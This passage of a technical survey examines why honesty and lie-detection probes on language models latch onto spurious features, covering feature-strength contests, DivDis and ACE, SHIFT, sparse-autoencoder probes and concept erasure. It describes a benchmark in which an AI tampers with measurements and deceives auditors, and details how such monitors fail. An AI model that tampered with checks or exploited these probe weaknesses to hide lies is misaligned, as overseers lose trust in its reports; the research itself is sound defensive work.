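| **Honesty, 1 to 10 positives** | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| **Spam, 50 to 150 positives** | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| **Honesty, 50 to 150 positives** | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The extra negatives therefore help most when positives are scarcest, but the benefit did not clearly carry over to new data. On spam text messages instead of emails, probes with 1 to 10 positives gained 0.012 in AUROC but lost 0.031 in recall, and probes with 50 to 150 positives lost on both measures.

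This does not contradict the case for subsampling, because Tyagi and Heimersheim studied a rare class, not rare groups. They did not label any spurious feature, so their scores could hide a probe's reliance on one. Suppose all the confirmed lies have an evasive tone. A large pool of honest answers probably includes some evasive ones, from which the probe can learn that tone alone does not make an answer a lie. But adding honest answers cannot provide an example of a lie in a plain tone. Suppose the probe adds one point for a lie and one for an evasive tone, and subtracts one for the absence of each. Evasive lies then score 2, evasive honest answers 0 and plain honest answers −2, so a threshold of 1 classifies all of them correctly, but the probe misses a plain lie, which scores 0.

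Generating more positives with another model may not fill this gap. Tyagi and Heimersheim had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write new spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse on average, apparently because they learned the style of the generated emails, some of which were nearly identical. The generator also works only from the few real examples, so it is likely to copy whatever they have in common, including their tone.

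## When two features always agree in training

If every confirmed lie has an evasive tone and every honest answer has a plain one, two of the four groups are empty: lies in a plain tone and honest answers in an evasive one. Reweighting the groups cannot make up for the missing examples. The labels fit tone as well as they fit lying, so the feature that the trained classifier uses depends on the learning method and on how the model represents the two features.

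### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to settle on the simplest feature that fits the labels, even if a more complicated one fits equally well, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. In a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues, networks trained on images of a handwritten digit above a car or truck relied on the digit alone. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that when two features predict the label equally well, networks favour the one that is easier to decode. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that training several networks and combining their answers does not help, because each network has the same bias.

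A digit is obviously a simpler feature than a vehicle. It is less obvious whether an emotional tone is simpler for a language model than a false claim, so this has to be measured.

### A strength score for text features

In 2026, researchers tested this with 37 features of text, using the small open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B. Each feature has two values, such as Spanish or English, code or no code, emotional or neutral, and accurate or containing a false claim. For each pair of features, they built training data in which the two always agreed. In one case, every passage in the first class was Spanish text with code, and every passage in the second was English prose. When they tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code, they found that it had learned to sort by language.

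They could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs of features. Each pair can be correlated in two ways (Spanish with code, or Spanish with prose), which gives 1,326 contests. Another language model wrote the passages, and a third checked that each one had the right values of both features. The two classes shared a list of topics, so topic could not serve as a shortcut.

The researchers compared fine-tuning the whole model to answer "X" or "Y" with training a linear probe on activations averaged over the passage. To score a contest between features A and B, they took the log-odds that the classifier gives to A's answer over B's and averaged them over the two kinds of test passage. The unit is the nat, and 5 nats correspond to odds of about 150 to 1. They then looked for a strength s for each feature such that

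score(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

The fitted strengths work like Elo ratings in chess. When the researchers left out one pair of features and fitted the strengths to the rest, they correctly predicted the winner of the missing pair in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. Differences in passage length and topic predicted the winner barely better than chance.

Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. In one contest, the training data paired false claims with an emotional tone and accurate claims with a neutral one. A test passage in which every sentence was false claimed, in a neutral tone, that the Mediterranean drains through a copper pipe beneath Gibraltar. The classifier put it in the "not emotional" class by 5.6 nats, or odds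 of about 270 to 1.

### What makes a feature strong

The calculation used for the XOR features also explains most of the ranking for the probe. If u and v are the vectors for the two features, the probe follows the feature with the longer vector, whatever the angle between them. Its margin is proportional to |u|² − |v|², which, like the strength formula, is one number for the first feature minus one for the second. The measured strengths closely followed the size of each feature's mean activation difference. This may be why leetspeak ranks so high, since it alters nearly every word in a passage, while a lie may change only a few.

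The fine-tuning results are harder to explain. The probe and fine-tuning rankings correlate at only 0.63, and some features, such as a random string planted once in the passage, are much stronger under fine-tuning than the averaged activations predict. The activation difference at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, predicts fine-tuning strength better, with a correlation of 0.85.

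The two methods also responded differently when the researchers tried to help the weaker feature:

| Change | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Naming the wanted feature in the prompt** | Helps in most contests | Almost no effect |
| **Exaggerating the weaker feature in the text** | 3.7 nats on average | 0.22 nats on average |
| **Reversing the direction of the correlation** | Sometimes changes the winner | Almost never does |

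The probe's activations came from a model that had read the same instruction before the passage, so naming the feature seems to change the model's answer but not how it represents the passage. Exaggeration meant, for instance, making every sentence a blatant lie. It changed the winner in only one of 663 probe contests, because clear contests were often decided by 5 to 20 nats. Under fine-tuning, it changed the winner in 58% of near-ties, but these were unstable anyway. In about 40% of those runs, the fine-tuned model gave nearly every passage the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes produced a classifier that used the other feature.

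Another experiment added examples from one of the two missing groups. A monitoring team would be in this position if it had evasive lies, plain honest answers and evasive honest answers, but no plain lies. The added group shifted nearly every contest towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifier correctly handled the group it had never seen in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, and most of the failures involved safety features such as lying. Examples from one missing group may therefore not be enough for honesty.

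Using larger models changed the fine-tuning results more than the probe results. The probe ranking was almost identical in four other models with up to 32 billion parameters (correlations of 0.98 to 0.99). When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety features became stronger, harmfulness the most, and naming the wanted feature worked even for lying.

The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but they give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. An AI system ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. They worry most about the generated passages. "Lying" here means only that the model reads false claims that another model wrote, and with 1.7 billion parameters, it may not have learned that some of them are false. The difference in activations could be larger or smaller when a model lies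 unprompted.

### Training classifiers to disagree

If the learning method favours the wrong feature, researchers can instead learn both features and choose between them later. DivDis, a method from Lee and colleagues, trains a network with several output layers, or heads. Every head must predict the training labels, but the heads must also make different predictions on unlabelled data where the features sometimes disagree. Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled ones include cows in the desert. One head can then learn to classify the animal and another the background.

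With fᵢ for head i, training minimizes

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

L is the usual loss on the labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when the predictions are independent. R stops a head from giving every unlabelled example the same label. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could use the same feature as another head and disagree with it everywhere by always giving the opposite answer.

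Someone then has to choose a head. They can label the few examples on which the heads disagree most, label a random sample, or look at which part of an input each head responds to. On a version of Waterbirds with complete correlation, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Choosing between two independently trained networks in the same way gave 36.0%. With four labels from the new data, DivDis did better than last-layer retraining did with 128 labels.

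DivDis assumes that the features are independent in the unlabelled data, because otherwise the correct pair of heads would have nonzero mutual information. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) analyse this assumption in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They use the term *mix rate* for the share of unlabelled examples on which the features disagree. If each feature is present half the time, independence means a mix rate of 0.5. *Agree to Disagree* introduced a related method, D-BAT, that rewards disagreement on every unlabelled example, so its ideal mix rate is 1.

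Suppose half of a model's unlabelled answers are lies, half have an evasive tone, and the two features disagree in 10% of answers. A perfect head for lying and a perfect head for tone would have a mutual information of 0.37 nats, which DivDis penalizes. The penalty reaches zero only if the heads disagree on half of the answers, so their error rates must add up to at least 40%. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* also found such methods highly sensitive to the data distribution.

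ACE, the method that Daniels and colleagues propose, needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. With two heads, it ranks the unlabelled examples by how probable it is that head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1, and takes the top k. It does the same for the opposite disagreement. It then adds to the labelled loss a multiple of

(1/k) Σᵢ [ℓ(0 | xᵢ, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | xᵢ, θ₂)] + (1/k) Σⱼ [ℓ(1 | xⱼ, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | xⱼ, θ₂)],

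where i runs over the first set of k examples, j over the second, and ℓ is the loss of a head with weights θ if the given answer were the true label. The heads thus become more confident where they already disagree most. With 1,000 unlabelled answers and a lower bound of 10% split evenly, k is 50, and this loss leaves the other 900 answers alone.

Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of heads minimizes the loss as long as the bound does not exceed the true rate for either kind of disagreement. Other pairs may minimize it too, and Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can learn to disagree based on an unrelated feature. Across six datasets with complete correlation, ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best of all methods when the true mix rate was 0.1. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but poorly below that. The evaluation used test labels to match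 heads to features, so these scores show whether the heads learned the two features, but not whether anyone could tell which head had learned which.

A researcher can set the bound without labels by raising it until the loss on held-out data increases sharply. This worked well on artificial datasets and moderately well on realistic ones, but Daniels and colleagues chose the cut-off using test results.

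### Detecting tampered measurements

The test of ACE most relevant to honesty uses a benchmark from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). The benchmark models an AI that manipulates the measurements people use to check its work, rather than achieving the result they want.

One of its four datasets turns the story of the guarded diamond into short Python programs. A vault starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. The program then takes three measurements, which are the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of any object in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". When all three are positive, the case is a *real positive* if the diamond is still there and a *fake positive* if it is gone. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but a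 rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has overwritten the functions that report shine and description.

The trusted part of the data contains no tampering, so the diamond and the measurements always agree. In the untrusted part, 10% of the examples are fake positives, and the detector gets no labels for whether the diamond is there. Its score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. Another dataset contains stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors instead. Probes trained on the trusted stories in that dataset scored well below 0.5, much like the probes trained on the ally's rounds in the ally-and-rival game.

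The best technique Roger and colleagues found on the diamonds and the stories uses failed tampering to detect successful tampering. If one measurement contradicts the others, something has probably interfered, so they train a probe to recognize such examples and apply it to cases where the measurements agree. The technique depends on the AI's tampering sometimes failing and leaving traces.

Daniels and colleagues used ACE without the untrusted measurements. One head should track the measurements and the other the diamond. In these datasets, nobody tampers when the outcome is good, so the two can disagree only when the measurements are positive and the diamond is missing. The head that outputs "no" when they disagree must therefore track the diamond. This rule replaces the labels that DivDis needs to choose a head.

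In tests by Daniels and colleagues, the probe for failed tampering had an AUROC of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of that score on the diamonds. It did less well on the stories, but still much better than the simple baselines and DivDis. The models had 350 million and 1 billion parameters, and the examples of tampering were either code templates written by people or fiction written by GPT-4. In the benchmark's most realistic dataset, a detector has to tell correct code from code that merely passes its tests. Roger and colleagues found no technique that did much better than simple baselines on that dataset, and Daniels and colleagues did not try ACE on it.

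DivDis and ACE add a way to choose a head and unlabelled data in which the two features disagree. Unlabelled answers from language models are plentiful, but lies may make up far less than 10% of ordinary use. Nobody knows the rate, so a safe lower bound could be close to zero. The rule from the tampering benchmark might partly apply here. A model is more likely to make a lie look honest than to make an honest answer look like a lie. So if one head tracks whether an answer looks honest and the other tracks whether it is honest, the answers on which they disagree are mostly lies.

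That helps only if one of the heads tracks honesty. Lying was among the weakest of the 37 text features, so a second head might well track length or formality instead. More heads could cover more features, but someone would need labelled lies to choose the right head.

### Deleting irrelevant features by hand

SHIFT, from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), uses neither extra labels nor unlabelled data from the task. It relies on a person's judgement of what the classifier ought to use. This requires a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation x as

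x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a direction from a long fixed list, b is a constant, and ε is the part of x the autoencoder fails to reproduce. For any x, most of the fᵢ are zero. People can often tell what the texts that activate a particular feature have in common.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on short online biographies, in which a classifier had to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and then proceeded as follows:

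1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each fᵢ were set to zero, and keep the features with a large effect. This left 67.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each of these features most, and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, such as features that promote words associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
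4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still switched off.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column gives the share of predictions that match the person's gender, which should be 50%.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original classifier** | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| **SHIFT** | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
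| **SHIFT with retraining** | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| **55 features chosen with gender labels** | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| **Trained on balanced data** | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though its own training data contained no female professors or male nurses. Choosing features by human judgement also worked better for the worst group than choosing 55 features by their measured effect on gender predictions. The researchers abandoned a version that used individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

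Much of the later work reuses the biographies example, including *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026). *Decoding Dark Matter* also replaced human selection of features with automatic selection based on gender labels in balanced data, information that SHIFT was meant to do without.

Gender is an easy case for human judgement, because a feature that responds to "she" and "her" is clearly irrelevant to a person's profession. For an honesty probe, a person could probably recognize and delete features for evasive tone, answer format or topic. A feature that activates on false statements would be harder to judge. It might track what the model represents as false, what most people believe is false or what sounds implausible, and the texts that activate it could look much the same in each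 case. SHIFT also cannot remove a shortcut hidden in ε, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. And if the autoencoder has no feature for honesty, deleting the other features leaves little information for a probe to use.

### Probes built from sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers can also train a probe on the numbers fᵢ instead of the raw activations. If a few features carry the concept, such a probe should be less likely to rely on anything else. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They selected the features, usually 16 or 128, whose means differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

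They then tested whether adding the sparse-autoencoder probes to a set of five standard methods would help. For each task, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its test score. Adding the probes slightly lowered the average test score under normal conditions, and did not meaningfully improve it when training data was scarce or the classes were unbalanced.

Ordinary logistic regression generalized better than the sparse-autoencoder probes across eight tasks in which the test data differed from the training data, for instance because the prompts were in another language. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it does not respond to the French phrase. The feature was relevant to the task but covered only part of the concept. A feature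 for lying that responds to lies about facts but not to lies about the model's own actions would have the same defect.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried an automated method similar to SHIFT. One language model described each of a probe's eight features, another ranked them by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked features. This raised AUROC on the changed data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, far less than the change in data had lowered it. They concluded that spurious features were not the main reason the probes generalized badly.

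The features were more useful for finding shortcuts than for avoiding them. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end in a space. However, an ordinary probe also revealed the punctuation shortcut. When the researchers ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

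These results are consistent with SHIFT. None of the eight tasks was built around a complete correlation, and if gender and profession always agree in training, a probe that selects features by how well they separate the classes will select gender features as readily as profession features. The improvement in SHIFT came from a person rejecting 55 of the 67 features. For honesty, the check on unrelated text may be the easier part to adopt, because it needs no autoencoder or labelled lies. If a lie detector responds most strongly to apologies or square brackets, its developers have found a shortcut and know which examples to collect next.

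## Erasing an unwanted concept from the activations

SHIFT needs a person who can recognize irrelevant features, whereas *concept erasure* needs labels for the unwanted concept, such as whether each answer follows its instruction. Researchers use these labels to calculate an edit that removes the concept from the activations, then fit the honesty probe to what remains.

### Iterative nullspace projection

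Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly deletes whatever a linear classifier uses to predict the concept:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict the concept.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along w, as in ablating a refusal direction.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

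One round of erasure is often not enough, because several directions can each encode part of the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%.

Each round of INLP also removes any other information that lies along the deleted direction, and the process can stall before the concept is gone. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), classifiers could still detect whether answers were correct, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.75, after 32 rounds of INLP on the activations of five language models. RLACE, which searches for the projection that best hides the concept, brought the AUROC to about 0.5, or chance, in all five. A simpler method is to delete the difference-of-means direction once. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), this hid gender from linear classifiers about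 as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relations between words less.

### Zero covariance and the smallest edit

*LEACE* (2023) explains why removing a single direction can be enough. Activations are *linearly guarded* against a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from them with a lower loss than a constant prediction. The paper proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently when every coordinate has zero covariance with the concept's label. A linear classifier's average score on a class equals its score on the class's mean activation, so equal means give equal average scores. With a convex loss such as the logistic loss, variation within the classes then cannot make the classifier better than a constant.

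For a yes-or-no concept z, let σ be the vector of covariances between z and each coordinate of x. An edit that replaces x with Px + b achieves guardedness if and only if Pσ = 0. Many matrices P meet this condition. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) chooses the edit with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. If μ is their mean and Σ their covariance matrix, which is assumed here to be invertible, the edited activation is

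x − σ · [a·(x − μ)] / (a·σ), with a = Σ⁻¹σ.

Up to scale, a·(x − μ) is the best linear prediction of z from x. LEACE therefore estimates how strongly the concept is present and subtracts a proportional multiple of σ from the activation.

Guardedness only requires P to map σ to zero. Deleting the component along σ would also achieve this, by moving each activation to the nearest point at right angles to σ. LEACE makes a smaller change on average because it doesn't require the edited activations to be at right angles to σ. To erase 18 parts of speech from a small language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds and still left some of the information readable.

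Refitting a classifier after erasure can undo part of the benefit. *LEACE* reports a test on the online biographies that measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognized their profession. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier to the erased activations raised it to 0.158. An honesty probe fitted after erasure is also fitted to erased activations, so it may lose part of the benefit in the same way.

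### An honesty coordinate and a compliance coordinate

A small example shows what erasure costs when the two features are correlated. Let the activations have two coordinates,

x₁ = y + noise and x₂ = z + noise,

where y is honesty and z is compliance with the instruction. Both have variance 1, their correlation is r, and the noise is independent of everything else. The covariance of the activations with z is then σ = (r, 1). A linear readout w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is uncorrelated with z only if w₁r + w₂ = 0, so it must be a multiple of x₁ − r·x₂. Its covariance with y is 1 − r²:

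| Correlation r | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covariance with honesty after erasure** | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 |

At r = 1, every eraser that guarantees guardedness on this data removes honesty completely, even though the activations have a separate coordinate for it.

The value r = 0.9 corresponds to the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 50 exceptions. If y and z are each +1 or −1, the average scores of the remaining readout are:

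| | Follows the instruction | Breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer** | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| **False answer** | −1.9 | −0.1 |

After erasure, the two common groups, true answers that follow the instruction and false ones that break it, are only 0.2 apart. If each coordinate has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC for truth falls from 0.998 with x₁ alone to 0.62.

Fitting the eraser to group-balanced data avoids this loss. In that data, r = 0 and σ = (0, 1), so LEACE deletes x₂ and leaves x₁ unchanged. Researchers can then apply the same edit to the original data, where x₁ keeps its full covariance of 1 with honesty. There, x₁ still correlates with compliance, but only because most honest answers comply.

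In the example, LEACE also changes the activations less than deleting the component along σ does. With r = 0.5 and negligible noise, the mean squared change is 1.25 for LEACE and 1.40 for deletion.

### Probes that delete the wrong feature

Another problem with INLP is that the classifiers it trains to find its directions can rely on features other than the concept's own. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a maximum-margin probe can do this even if the concept's own features predict it perfectly. Giving a correlated feature some weight increases the margin if that feature helps on the examples nearest the boundary.

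Suppose a compliance probe has learned the weights (0.5, 1) instead of (0, 1). Deleting that direction moves a true answer that follows the instruction from (1, 1) to (0.4, −0.2), and a true answer that breaks it from (1, −1) to (1.2, −0.6). An honesty probe that reads only x₁ scored both answers 1 before the edit. It now scores them 0.4 and 1.2, so the edit meant to remove compliance has made the honesty probe's score depend on it.

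Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use the unwanted concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. In one task, the classifier detected number words and the unwanted concept was sentence length. After enough rounds of INLP, accuracy fell to 50% at every level of correlation between label and concept, including zero. In another task, the classifier detected contradictions and the concept was negation, and accuracy fell to chance at every level except zero. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. When label and concept agreed in 80% of examples, the researchers stopped as soon as accuracy on number words began to drop. Changing a sentence's length then changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

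They also tested adversarial removal, which trains a network so that a second classifier cannot find the concept in its activations. This method also caused clean classifiers, which had not been using the concept, to start using it. They recommend testing any removal method on a clean classifier first.

LEACE calculates σ directly, so it avoids the tilt that comes from maximizing a margin. But on correlated data σ is (r, 1), which includes part of the honesty direction. Balancing the groups therefore fixes this for LEACE in the two-coordinate example, but Kumar and colleagues' results show that balancing may not be enough for INLP.

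### Erased overall, readable within each class

Across all the answers in the table of scores above, compliance has no covariance with the readout. But among the true answers, those that follow the instruction average 0.1 and those that break it average 1.9. Anyone who knows that an answer is true can therefore use its score to guess whether it follows the instruction.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear readouts whenever the two labels are correlated. Suppose a score averages m₁ for true answers and m₀ for false ones, regardless of compliance. In the example, 95% of the compliant answers and 5% of the others are true, so the compliant answers score 0.9(m₁ − m₀) higher on average. Guardedness over the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero, so m₁ = m₀ and the score contains no information about truth.

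They tested this on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase was the chest tube often used to treat it. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. On new images, classifiers that also received the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. The AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. This matches the example, where the pairs that follow the correlation lose the most separation.

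The alternative, TC-LEACE, calculates the covariance between the activations and the unwanted concept separately within each task class, then removes the resulting directions. In the two-coordinate example, both classes give the direction (0, 1), so TC-LEACE produces the same result as group-balanced data without discarding any examples. On the X-rays, it raised the AUROC for collapsed lungs to 0.865 and hid the tube within each diagnosis about as well as LEACE did. The advantage appeared only where task and concept were strongly correlated. *Null It Out* had described the same problem in 2020, noting that gender might still be predictable among nurses alone. Its refined method trains each round's gender classifier on a single profession.

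For an honesty probe, guardedness within each class is the better target. A clean probe should give a lie the same score whether or not the user asked for it, but its scores may correlate with compliance if honesty does. TC-LEACE still needs enough examples of all four groups. Only 170 of the 19,237 X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which left about 100 for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. A large language model's activations have several times as many dimensions.

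### Preserving the covariance with the task

SPLINCE, from Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, addresses the loss of task information directly. It adds a second condition to LEACE's. The edit must map the covariance with the concept to zero and leave the covariance with the task label unchanged:

P·Cov(x, z) = 0 and P·Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

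Among the edits that satisfy both, it picks the one that changes the activations least.

In the two-coordinate example, Cov(x, y) is (1, r). The r in the second place is there only because honest answers tend to comply, and SPLINCE preserves it along with the rest. The edited activation is

(1, r) · (x₁ − r·x₂) / (1 − r²).

This is the same readout as before, scaled up and copied into both coordinates. With r = 0.9, the average scores in the first coordinate are 0.53 and 10 for true answers, and −10 and −0.53 for false ones. The covariance with honesty is 1 again, but half of it comes from the 5% of answers in the rare groups. The two common groups are no easier to tell apart than after LEACE, because the noise has grown by the same factor as the gap between them. SPLINCE preserves honesty alone only if the data used to measure the covariance is free of the correlation, and in this example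 LEACE removes none of the honesty signal on such data. At r = 1 the two conditions cannot both be met.

Holsteg and colleagues prove that if two projections map the same directions to zero, a linear classifier refitted without a penalty makes the same predictions after either one. SPLINCE can therefore improve on LEACE only if the classifier is refitted with a penalty or not refitted at all. With an L2 penalty, SPLINCE had better worst-group accuracy on biographies and toxic comments when the correlation was strong.

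Holsteg and colleagues also applied the edits to language models without refitting, to remove stereotypes about professions while keeping facts, such as a waitress being a woman. Before the edits, a one-unit increase in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" in Llama 2 7B by 15.7. This factor was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE, so SPLINCE made the model rely more on the factual cue than it had originally. The researchers say they have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps.

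For honesty, the result also depends on what the task label measures. If the label records whether the prompt asked for deception, SPLINCE preserves the activations' covariance with that instruction.

### What linear erasure leaves in place

Nonlinear classifiers can often recover a concept after linear erasure. In *Null It Out*, a small neural network identified gender with 85.0% accuracy where linear classifiers were at chance. A study by He and colleagues used LEACE to erase attributes from photographs of faces. On new photographs, linear classifiers had AUROCs of about 0.55, while small neural networks had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that preventing all nonlinear recovery without destroying other information is infeasible without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), LEACE was reliable, but erasers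 that also target quadratic information backfired, and the paper recommends caution with them.

A linear honesty probe cannot use most of this remaining information. An exception is the exclusive or of truth and compliance, which models may represent along its own direction. On group-balanced data, this combination has no covariance with compliance, so LEACE does not remove it.

Classifiers with more than two classes can also leak an erased concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove that, under certain assumptions, the answers of a yes-or-no linear classifier cannot reveal a concept against which the activations are guarded. They also give a counterexample with four classes, in which each quadrant of a plane holds one cluster of points and the concept is present in two opposite quadrants and absent in the other two. No straight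 line separates the points with the concept from those without it, but a four-class classifier can identify the quadrant, which reveals the concept. In the online biographies, classifiers with 4 to 8 classes, trained to leak as much as possible, recovered gender perfectly after erasure. A probe that only separates lies from honest answers avoids this problem. A probe that distinguishes lies, mistakes, evasions and honest answers might not, and neither might a language model, since it chooses among thousands of tokens.

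Erasure at one layer may not last through the next. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a linear probe could explain 90% of a quantity's variance before LEACE was applied and none afterward. After one more attention step, the quantity was almost as readable as without the edit. *LEACE* proposes *concept scrubbing* for this problem, which fits and applies an eraser at every layer in turn. Scrubbing would be needed to stop the model itself from using compliance, but not to stop a probe at the edited layer from using it.

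### Erasing compliance, persona or topic

No published experiment seems to have erased compliance, persona or topic from a model's activations and then trained an honesty probe on the result. The case for trying this is strongest for compliance. Researchers who have labelled, group-balanced answers can train the honesty probe on them directly, without erasure. But an eraser needs no honesty labels, so researchers can fit it to other data. In one of Jayabahu's control experiments, the model's responses stated no value, so none of them could be a lie. Probes could still detect whether the prompt had asked for honesty or deception. An eraser fitted to such responses could remove the instruction from the activations for a dataset in which the model lies exactly when told to. In the two-coordinate example, this would leave x₁ intact even at r = 1.

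This works only if the instruction changes the activations the same way in both kinds of text, and nobody has tested whether it does. It would not have helped in the ally-and-rival game, because anyone who can label the prescribed answer in the rival's rounds also knows the true answer.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers indirect evidence about erasing persona-related concepts. A probe that separated falsehoods believed in a historical character's era from other falsehoods was nearly at right angles to the truth probe, so erasing what it detects might remove little of what the truth probe uses. However, the angle between two probes can mislead. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the ordinary cosine similarity between truth probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred to each other's data,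 while a version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary explained 98%.

Ying and colleagues also made the nearest direct attempt, although they erased kinds of truth instead of spurious features. They used Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), lies told to agree with a user, and statements made under an instruction to be dishonest. They first used a version of INLP to extract directions that separated true from false in every domain. After deleting these and the directions that several domains shared, they found others that worked well in one domain and were close to chance elsewhere. When they erased one type of truth with LEACE, probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data but transferred to only some of the other types.

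These results give reason to doubt that erasing topic would yield a clean honesty direction. LEACE would give all topics the same mean activation, but it would not remove a direction that separates true from false only in medical statements, because that direction is not a difference between topic means. A probe trained on medical statements could still rely on it. Ying and colleagues got good results in every domain by training one probe on all the domains together, without erasing anything. Von Klinski and colleagues likewise report that the eight published truth and deception probes they compared differ mainly in their training data.

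A direction that separates true statements from false ones across domains may still be poor for controlling a model's behavior. When Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, but the general direction slightly reduced it.

Existing work on harm and refusal uses erasure for other purposes. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses LEACE to erase information about whether a prompt is political. In one test, *MANCE* (2026), a method that can build on LEACE, erases the safety label of responses and tries to preserve their helpfulness. A clean harm probe would require erasing helpfulness and preserving safety instead.

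## Honesty features: what the probes track

Since 2023, researchers have trained honesty probes on plain statements, on instructions to deceive and on role-play. Later tests showed that the probes trained on each kind of data also tracked some feature other than honesty.

### Truth directions and the word "not"

The earliest of these probes were trained on true and false statements. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann objected that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not", so the classifiers had apparently learned something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark examined this objection using statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" and the same statements with "not" added.

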